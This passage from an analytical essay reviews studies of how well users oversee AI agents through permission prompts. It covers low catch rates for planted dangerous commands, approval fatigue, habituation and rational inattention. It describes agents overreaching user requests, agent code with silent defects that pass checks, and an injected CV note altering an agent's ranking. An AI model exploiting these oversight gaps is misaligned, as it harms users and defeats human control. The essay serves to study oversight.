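No other vendor of coding agents appears to have published an approval rate comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI's 99% figure is for a model standing in for the user. Cursor's *run modes* explains how much its agent may do without asking but gives no figures on how users answer. The mode Cursor recommends for most people runs known-safe actions immediately, puts shell commands in a sandbox where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. An approval rate from Cursor would be hard to compare with Claude Code's, because the two products ask about different actions.

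There also seem to be no production figures for browsing agents, which click and type on websites for their users. The nearest evidence is *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a small laboratory study in which eight people each spent 45 minutes on five tasks with several agents, including a browser agent. The researchers asked participants how often they would like to confirm the agent's steps. Such a short session can show what people prefer, but not how they answer prompts after weeks of use.

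The figures for Claude Code could be too high or too low for browsing agents, because the two kinds of agent may differ in how easily a user can judge a request and undo its effects. Many people can understand a request to buy a particular plane ticket, while fewer can interpret a shell script. But a purchase or a sent message may be harder to undo than a code change, since a programmer can usually restore an earlier version.

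### What users say they do

Surveys cover several vendors and include direct questions about attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
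| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile, since many people who say they pay close attention don't say they read the requests carefully. Some may mean that they look for particular details. In the same survey, 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests came to look alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

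About 77% of respondents also said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. If these reports are accurate, this selective attention raises Δ. A user who skims a hundred harmless requests but reads the one that would delete a database prevents most of the possible loss, even though their average level of attention is low.

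However, the strategy works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. Zhong and colleagues point to the command "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains. A user who scrutinizes only deletions would probably approve it.

A larger survey suggests that even this selective attention has gaps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Most used more than one agent, and Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex were all common. For at least one of the seven types, 64% said they often did so. The share was highest for access to the internet or connected tools, at 36%. It was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, which is sensible, but even there it was 21%.

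This result is consistent with Salerno and colleagues' finding that 20.6% said they approve by default. Someone who examines every deletion but approves web requests without examining them would count towards the 64% and could truthfully say they don't approve by default.

Developers who closely review the code that agents write are not noticeably more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who closely review most or all of the code, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. However, those who inspect the exact changes to each file were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without a close look.

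Wu and colleagues found that developers who give their agents more freedom tended to review the remaining requests less closely and were no more likely to use other safeguards. This conflicts with the more hopeful reading of Anthropic's autonomy study, in which experienced users give up approvals but watch the agent more actively. Both findings can be true, since Anthropic measured interruptions, while Wu and colleagues asked about approvals and safeguards such as restricted access.

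Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become less careful than the 33.6% who admit it. People also can't reliably report on requests they didn't read.

Knowing the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people read more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more requests. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported reviewing six of the seven types of action less closely than other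 developers did.

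## How often do users catch a harmful action?

Researchers measure catch rates by planting harmful actions and counting how many people stop them. In experiments published in 2026, the catch rate ranged from about 5% to 76%, depending on who was answering, what information the prompt included and how many prompts they had already answered.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment, where they answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

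The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer, the model that takes the user's place in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed.

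| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer model blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding a tester as a second check behind the reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

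Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat, which suggests the commands planted late were no harder to recognise than those planted early.

This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue at permission prompts, but it compares different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to swap in that command. If the vendor went by the clock, testers who clicked quickly would have answered more prompts before the command appeared, and they may have been careless from the start. The comparison is much sounder if the vendor picked a prompt number at random.

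It also does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so there is no false-veto rate to compare with the catch rate. Claude Code's real users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. By then, they would have been close to the imaginary overseer who refuses 3% of requests at random.

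The 13.6% could be too low for real work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had no files to lose, and they probably knew less about which commands belonged there than a developer would in a familiar codebase. But the figure could also be too high, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and people tend to take more care when watched. Real users presumably also meet a clearly dangerous command much less often than once a session.

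The testers' expertise is unclear as well. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, but the caption to Anthropic's chart of the results describes them as "paid developers". Some testers may therefore have read the command and missed the danger because they couldn't interpret it. The article gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

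Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It published the figures when it announced that auto mode would soon become Claude Code's default on most plans, and a low catch rate for humans supports that decision, so an independent replication would be useful. But small choices in the analysis can't explain a gap of 75 points, and the more serious doubt is whether the set-up resembles real work.

### Actions the user never asked for

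People did much better in an experiment where supervising was their only task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, including reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each action came with a plain description that gave the recipient, the data or the amount of money.

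One group approved or denied every action. A second group had help from a model, which let eight of the necessary actions through and referred the other ten actions, including all seven that overreached, to the user. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

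| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when shown | All overreach stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, on every action | 18 | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| A model first, then the user | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who judged every action refused only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were roughly ten times as likely to refuse an overreaching action as a necessary one. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. They were useful overseers by the standard of the off-switch game, even though they approved two in five overreaching actions.

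The rules settled few decisions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. Of the 245 overreaching actions in that group, 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of those. "Never" rules blocked another 31, and "allow" rules let the other 15 run. The clearest case is private information. Every private-data action that day was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreaching actions, but 23 of 35 users chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

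People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts from it, so the prompts behind the 66.8% went only to people who had already shown some willingness to say yes. The figure therefore can't establish that writing rules makes people careless afterwards. The last column of the table is a fairer comparison because it counts every overreaching action, whether or not a prompt appeared. There the group with rules still did worse than the group that judged each action, by about 20 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). More than half of the rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but the gap was larger, at 25 points, for the 16 who joined before then. The weaker protection looks real, but its cause is still unknown.

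Approving these actions may not always have been a mistake. In the group that judged every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding the airport call raises that group's catch rate from 60% to 68%. Some people may also have welcomed the $12 travel insurance. In the off-switch game, an action can have a positive U even if the user never requested it.

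Before the simulated day in Yan's study, participants said what an assistant should do in eight situations, including ones where it reads private messages or posts publicly without being told to. In the rules group, 56 later prompts were for overreaching actions of a kind that the same participant had said an assistant should "never" take. Participants approved 24 of these (43%). Some may have changed their minds once they saw the particular case, but it is hard to believe all did.

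The same questions probably made people more alert, because they described several kinds of overreach minutes before the real prompts appeared. No product does this for its users. The session lasted about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at risk. Participants in all three groups, including those with the weakest protection, reported feeling highly in control.

### Defects that pass the checks

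Programmers' confidence was an equally poor guide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three, and a coding agent to write the solutions. In each round the agent produced one correct solution, one with a visible failure that automatic checks flagged, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

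In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, since the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

Participants resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between the rounds they saw the results of their first three solutions, so many of them learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Practice may also have helped. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent defect in place. Seeing their first results barely changed their confidence.

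Few of these people were rubber-stamping. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to look over its own work. Much of this effort went to the wrong place:

- In 23 cases the extra checking was generic and didn't target any particular requirement.
- In 5 cases participants tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
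- In another 5 they produced output that exposed the defect and failed to see what it meant.

They recognised the defect through targeted checks in 30 cases but failed to fix it in 4 of those. Recognition is the better measure for comparison with permission prompts, since a user who spots a problem can refuse without knowing how to fix it. By that measure, the catch rate was about 42% over both rounds.

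Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The resolution rate varied even more between tasks than between people. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one.

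The results differed with the order of the tasks. Twelve participants met the silent defect directly after the visible failure, and they resolved 12 of 24. Another six had a correct task between the two, and they resolved 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure puts people on guard and that a single success relaxes them again. If the same happens at permission prompts, a near miss would protect a user only briefly, because many harmless requests usually come between bad ones.

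The evidence for this is thin, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. It rests on six people, and the two groups worked on partly different tasks, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round were resolved, which implies 14 successes, but the two groups add up to 13. The difference could matter because one more success among the six people would double their rate.

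Seeing a failure also had no overall benefit. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is less clear, however, because everyone had already seen a failure in the first round before starting the second.

### Watching a browsing agent

A browsing agent's user has to judge both the agent and the website it visits. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, and dark patterns. Dark patterns are web designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, and a common example is a pre-ticked box consenting to share data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching a recording of Operator. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted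 as disagreement.

Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that it increased avoidance of the dark pattern in only ten. In four tasks, people always avoided the dark pattern whether or not they were supervising, and in two they avoided it less often when supervising. Averaged over all 16 tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to 85% with supervision.

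Part of that increase came from Operator itself. In an earlier phase of the study, with nobody supervising, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns, which left a supervisor with little to catch. In the other five tasks, it stopped and asked the user to confirm. Those five are the closest thing in the study to a permission prompt, and supervisors avoided the dark pattern in about 54% of them, compared with 33% for people working alone. These averages are rough because the figure for each task comes from only about a dozen people or fewer.

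The gains also have a downside that the study doesn't measure. Supervisors often ended a task as soon as Operator did something they hadn't expected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoids the dark pattern, but the user doesn't get what they wanted. Some of these successes may count as errors in a false-veto rate.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of responses when supervising and 59% when working alone. That difference could easily be chance in a study this small, but the participants' own accounts also suggest narrower attention. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen, or at the one tab it had opened. One said that the agent "clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

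Users don't reliably catch an agent's errors even when they can read a log of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people work with a browsing agent that recorded each step in text and screenshots. In one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer that the person hadn't corrected. In another, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart on the screen held two. When the researchers redesigned the display, a new group of 12 found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate at judging the answers. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the original display.

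Most people may not notice a problem if they aren't asked to make a decision. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

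| Warning that participants saw | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A dialog that interrupted them when the output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% correctly identified what had happened. These figures describe what people said they noticed, and nobody had to stop anything, so they aren't catch rates. The differences between the warnings are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 people per warning in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another.

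### Why the catch rates differ so much

The wording of a prompt by itself makes a large difference to how often users catch a harmful action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

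Four groups of 20 saw different versions of the prompt. The group that saw a short description of the action stopped 45% of the harmful requests, and the group that saw its exact details stopped 57%. A third version added the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and that group stopped 68%. The last version presented the same facts as the log but also stated the consequence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. That group stopped 76%.

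Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from the log to the stated consequence, added eight points, which could be chance with groups this small. People also became more suspicious in general, refusing 8% of the safe requests with the short description and 14% with the stated consequence. The typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in how easily people could check an answer. With the interrupting dialog, noticing rose from about 10% to 50% in a web search task, but only from about 8% to 15% in a travel comparison task.

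The next table puts the results on explicit approval requests side by side.

| Study and condition | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Harmful requests | Earlier requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late in a session | about 5% | not reported | one per session | 50 or more |
| Anthropic, early in a session | about 17% | not reported | one per session | fewer |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | 8% | 50% | at most 13 |
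| Yan, user judges every action | 60% | 6% | 39% | at most 17 |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 76% | 14% | 50% | at most 13 |

Plain wording helps explain Yan's 60%, since understanding "permanently delete an old work timesheet" takes no technical knowledge. It explains less about Anthropic's testers, who saw a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. If they could read shell commands, something other than unclear wording kept their catch rate down.

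Harmful requests were also far more common in the experiments with high catch rates. Someone who has just refused two bad requests has much more reason to read the next one than someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row. Hossain and colleagues warn that their even split of safe and harmful requests is unlike real use, and expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

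Yan's results don't fit this explanation well. Overreaching actions made up 7 of every 10 prompts in the group with a model's help and 7 of 18 in the group that judged everything, yet the group with help stopped slightly fewer of them. Perhaps they assumed the model had already removed the worst. None of these experiments varied only the share of harmful requests, so the size of its effect is unknown.

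The number of earlier prompts accounts for less of the spread than the term "approval fatigue" might suggest. Yan's 60% is 55 points above the 5% of Anthropic's late testers, and only 12 of those points separate the late testers from the early ones. The early testers were already missing five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue might explain a further drop during a long day, but it can't explain why their catch rate started so low.

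What people thought their job was may be a better explanation. Yan told participants that their job was to "make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant", and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only reviewed requests. Anthropic's testers had come to do a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it. Li and colleagues' participants also had their own task, and one said they missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems".

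Developers who use a coding agent are mostly in the testers' position, because they want working code and the prompt delays it. The 5% to 17% range is therefore probably a better guide to their behaviour than Yan's 60%, even though it comes from a company with an interest in the answer. Yan's figure is closer to what people can manage when they focus on the prompt.

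## Why do users stop reading prompts?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands at the start of a session and nearly all of them by the end. Psychologists know of three processes that could cause this. People respond less to something they have seen many times (habituation), overlook things that rarely turn up (the prevalence effect), and check a system less once it has proved reliable (automation complacency). Users may also stop for an economic reason, because reading a prompt takes more effort than it is worth.

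### Habituation

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) adopts an account of habituation in which the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it and compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and, without deciding to, pays less attention to the warning itself. Attention partly recovers after a break.

The brain's response to a security warning starts to weaken within a few showings. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screenshots, six times each. Activity in visual areas and several other regions fell steadily over the six showings, and in most regions it fell about as much for warnings as for screenshots. Participants only had to say whether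 each image was common in their experience, so the scans can't show that weaker activity leads to worse decisions.

Vance and colleagues studied users' decisions in a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told the students not to install any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them on the list. The students refused 87% of these apps at first and 64% after three weeks.

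Forbidden permissions were too common for rarity to explain this decline, since about 37% of the warnings listed one. The students also still cared about them at the end, rating them 6.03 out of 7 for concern, compared with 1.97 for the harmless permissions. They saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, and a coding agent can produce more prompts than that in minutes.

The best evidence for habituation comes from varying the warnings' appearance. After three weeks, the 47 students whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or animation still refused 76% of the forbidden apps, while those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%. The changes gave students no information about an app's risk, so the gap suggests that the second group had stopped noticing the warnings rather than reconsidered the risk. Learning may still explain part of the decline in both groups, since the apps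 were safe and nothing bad happened to students who installed them.

Permission prompts look the same each time even when the command inside them changes, so users can miss the change. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, reviewed by Vance and colleagues, people dismissed the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its text then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that habituation to everyday notifications also carries over to security warnings, even if people can consciously tell the two apart. A hundred prompts about running tests could therefore dull a user's response to one about deleting a database.

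Data from ordinary web browsing also support this, though less clearly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, including certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate warning 82% of the time, typically in about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, which were much rarer, 57% of the time, typically in about 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

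Some users never start reading, and habituation to a particular prompt can't explain that. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) observed 25 Android users when phones still listed an app's permissions before every installation. Only 17% paid attention to the list while installing an app, and 42% didn't know that permissions existed. In a separate survey of 308 users, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, so most users might not have fully understood the list even if they had paid attention to it.

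### Rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people looking for a target among other objects miss it more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. When Wolfe's team reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

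Harmful commands may appear in fewer than 1% of prompts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A harmful action that appears once in 1,000 prompts would fall in the second group. But players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference.

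Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. An early explanation was that searchers become biased towards answering "absent". Such a bias makes sense when the answer is nearly always "absent", and at a permission prompt it would lower the false-veto rate along with the catch rate. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses occurred because people had seen the target but answered too quickly, and that they caught these mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last response. A user who approves a coding agent's action too quickly may not be able to correct the mistake, because the agent may already have deleted the files.

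Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The evidence depends on people's own reports, and those who felt unsure of an answer may have been more likely to say their mind had wandered. The researchers tried to limit this by never telling participants whether an answer was right.

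All of these experiments use pictures or shapes, while a permission prompt usually shows a line or two of text. The user only has to read the command, not search a cluttered screen for it. Mind wandering and hasty answers could affect both tasks, but the size of the effect may be different for prompts than for visual search.

### A reliable agent

Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has worked well so far. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence, much of it from simulated flying. In a typical experiment, people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitors the engines, and they have to notice when it misses a fault. They miss more of its failures if it has been consistently reliable than if its reliability has varied. Experts are susceptible too, and simple practice doesn't eliminate the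 problem.

Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. People whose only job is to monitor the system do much better. A similar gap appeared between full-time supervisors and busy testers in the experiments on AI agents.

Medical researchers usually distinguish trusting a system too much from ignoring its warnings. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call these automation bias and alert fatigue. Automation bias leads a doctor to follow the software, while alert fatigue leads the doctor to disregard it. At a permission prompt, both lead to approval. Some users approve because they trust the agent and others because they want to dismiss an interruption, so we can't distinguish the two problems by looking at approval rates.

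An experiment could test whether the prompts themselves cause users to stop reading. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring habituation by comparing people who have had a system's help on every decision with people who receive it for the first time at the same point. For coding agents, this would mean turning prompts on late for some users and planting a dangerous command soon afterwards. If those users caught it more often than users who had answered prompts all day, the prompts themselves would explain the difference, not tiredness or growing trust in the agent. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

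The word "complacency" also implies that people check less than they should. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed fault doesn't prove this, because even someone who checks as often as it's worthwhile will miss some faults. To show that a user is complacent, one has to know how much checking would be worth their time.

### What reading is worth

Suppose a user will approve a prompt unless they read it, and that reading has a fixed cost. Perfect reading would prevent all of the expected harm, so it pays only if

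reading cost < P(harm) × loss

In the example where 1 action in 1,000 loses 500 and the rest gain 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so even reading a prompt perfectly is worth at most half the gain from one routine action.

Suppose a routine action saves the user one minute. The harmful one then loses the user 500 minutes, or about a working day, and perfect reading saves an average of 30 seconds per prompt. A user who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 prompts would spend 500 minutes reading, as much time as the reading saved.

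Real users miss some harmful actions and refuse some good ones, so their reading is worth less. Yan's participants had a 60% catch rate and a 6% false-veto rate, which makes reading worth 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 minutes per prompt at these stakes, or 14 seconds. They took about eight seconds, so reading would be worth their time. The best rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a 76% catch rate and a 14% false-veto rate, also make reading worth about 14 seconds. But those participants typically took 33 seconds, so they would have done better to approve everything. Both groups would probably do worse if harmful requests were this rare.

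The result depends on numbers that users rarely know. If the harmful action destroyed a month's work instead of a day's, perfect reading would save an average of about ten minutes per prompt, and careful reading would save far more time than it took in both cases. If the loss were still a day's work but only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, perfect reading would save an average of three seconds per prompt.

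### The price of information

People can glance at a prompt or check only the file name, but a model in which reading takes a fixed effort allows them only to read the whole prompt or skip it. In the theory of rational inattention, a person can choose to find out any amount. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims treated attention as a limited capacity for taking in information, measured, like the capacity of a communication channel, by how much it reduces uncertainty. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the idea to a person choosing among a few options.

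In this model, the user pays a price λ for each unit of information about U, and chooses both what to learn and how to respond. If p is the share of all prompts that the user approves, the best policy approves an action worth U with probability

π(U) = p·exp(U/λ) / (p·exp(U/λ) + 1 − p)

When information takes little effort to acquire, π(U) is close to 1 for good actions and close to 0 for bad ones. As the effort increases, the user's answer depends less on U and more on p, which is in effect their habit.

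The user also chooses p. After subtracting the cost of information, a policy of this form is worth

V(p) = λ·E[ln(p·exp(U/λ) + 1 − p)]

This curve bends downwards in p, so approving everything is optimal exactly when V is still rising, or level, at p = 1. Its slope there is λ(1 − E[exp(−U/λ)]). Approving every prompt unread is therefore the best policy if and only if

E[exp(−U/λ)] ≤ 1

*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) gives a general test for when a person should never choose some option. For each possible state of the world, the test divides exp(value/λ) for the neglected option by the average of exp(value/λ) over the options the person does choose. The person is right to neglect the option if this ratio averages no more than 1 across states. Here the neglected option is stopping, which is worth 0, and the only chosen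 option is approving, which is worth U. The ratio is 1/exp(U/λ), so the test gives the same condition.

The condition can hold only if actions are beneficial or neutral on average. If they are harmful on average, the mean of exp(−U/λ) is greater than 1 for every value of λ, and a user who doesn't read the prompt should refuse. In the next table, the gain stays at 1 and the loss at 500, while the frequency of harm varies.

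| Harmful actions | Most that reading can be worth, per prompt | Price λ at which approving everything unread becomes optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | about 399 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | about 111 |

In the first row, approving an action unread loses about 4 on average, so a user who doesn't read does best to refuse everything. Reading is valuable here because it lets the user approve the good actions.

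The prices in the last column are large compared with a gain of 1 because each prompt contains very little information by this measure. A user who is already 99.9% sure that an action is fine has little uncertainty left to remove. Perfect knowledge would take about 0.008 units of information per prompt, so it would be better than not reading at any price below about 63. Between 63 and 399, the best policy is partial attention.

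Rational inattention theory assumes that checking for a danger takes little effort when the danger is rare, but a shell script takes just as long to read whether 1 in 10 such scripts is harmful or 1 in 1,000. The calculation that treats this effort as fixed is probably more accurate for users who have to work out what a command does. Rational inattention better describes users who can spot a warning sign at a glance, and it suggests that they should rarely stop looking altogether.

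### Is approving without reading irrational?

Approving prompts unread can be rational. Suppose a harmless action is worth 1 to the user, a harmful one is worth −500, and the effort of reading a prompt subtracts 0.6. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reader averages 0.999 − 0.6 = 0.399 per prompt, while a user who approves everything unread averages 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499. But approving everything leaves Δ, the AI's incentive to defer to the user, at 0, so a choice that is rational for the user can still violate the off-switch game's assumption of a rational overseer.

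Several findings suggest that users do weigh the drawbacks of heeding a warning against the risk of ignoring it. People clicked through only 7% to 23% of the malware and phishing warnings based on Google's list of malicious websites, which is almost never wrong. They clicked through 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, but these are often false alarms caused by badly configured websites. Akhawe and Felt acknowledge that ignoring such false alarms may be rational. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a higher reward, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

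Users of coding agents describe similar trade-offs. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they are more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects. Three interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works inside a sandbox, where it can do less damage. One complained that reading every prompt would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

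To decide rationally whether to read a prompt, a user needs a realistic idea of the risk, and experience is a poor guide to rare harm. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, about 61% of users will encounter none in their first 500 prompts, and they could easily conclude that the agent is safer than it is. Those who did encounter one may have approved it without noticing, particularly if the damage appeared later or fell on somebody else. Even when users know about harm to others, such as a colleague losing a week's work, they may not count it as part of the loss.

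The misplaced confidence of Yan's participants and of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers suggests that people are also unaware of many of their lapses. A person whose mind has wandered hasn't weighed the effort of reading against its benefit. The economic account doesn't easily explain why developers of safety-critical systems in Wu and colleagues' survey reported reviewing less carefully than other developers, though they may have had other safeguards.

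The behaviour of the students in the app-store experiment is even harder to explain as rational. They were using their own phones, knew which permissions were forbidden and still cared about them, and risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Their warnings listed permissions in plain words, so reading one took seconds. If they had decided that reading wasn't worthwhile, a change of colour or animation should have made little difference. One could reply that a striking design makes a warning easier to notice, but then habituation is part of the effort of paying attention, and the two explanations are compatible.

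Anthropic's test can't settle why users stop reading prompts, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. For them, P(harm) × loss was close to zero, so the economic account predicts that they would approve almost everything from the start. It explains the drop from 17% to 5% less well, since the stakes didn't change during a session, unless the testers gradually learned that the prompts were safe to ignore. The low starting point looks more like a judgement that reading wasn't worth the effort, and the later decline looks more like habituation. Paying some testers for each dangerous command they stopped would show how much of the inattention was a choice.

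## Does the Boltzmann model fit an inattentive user?

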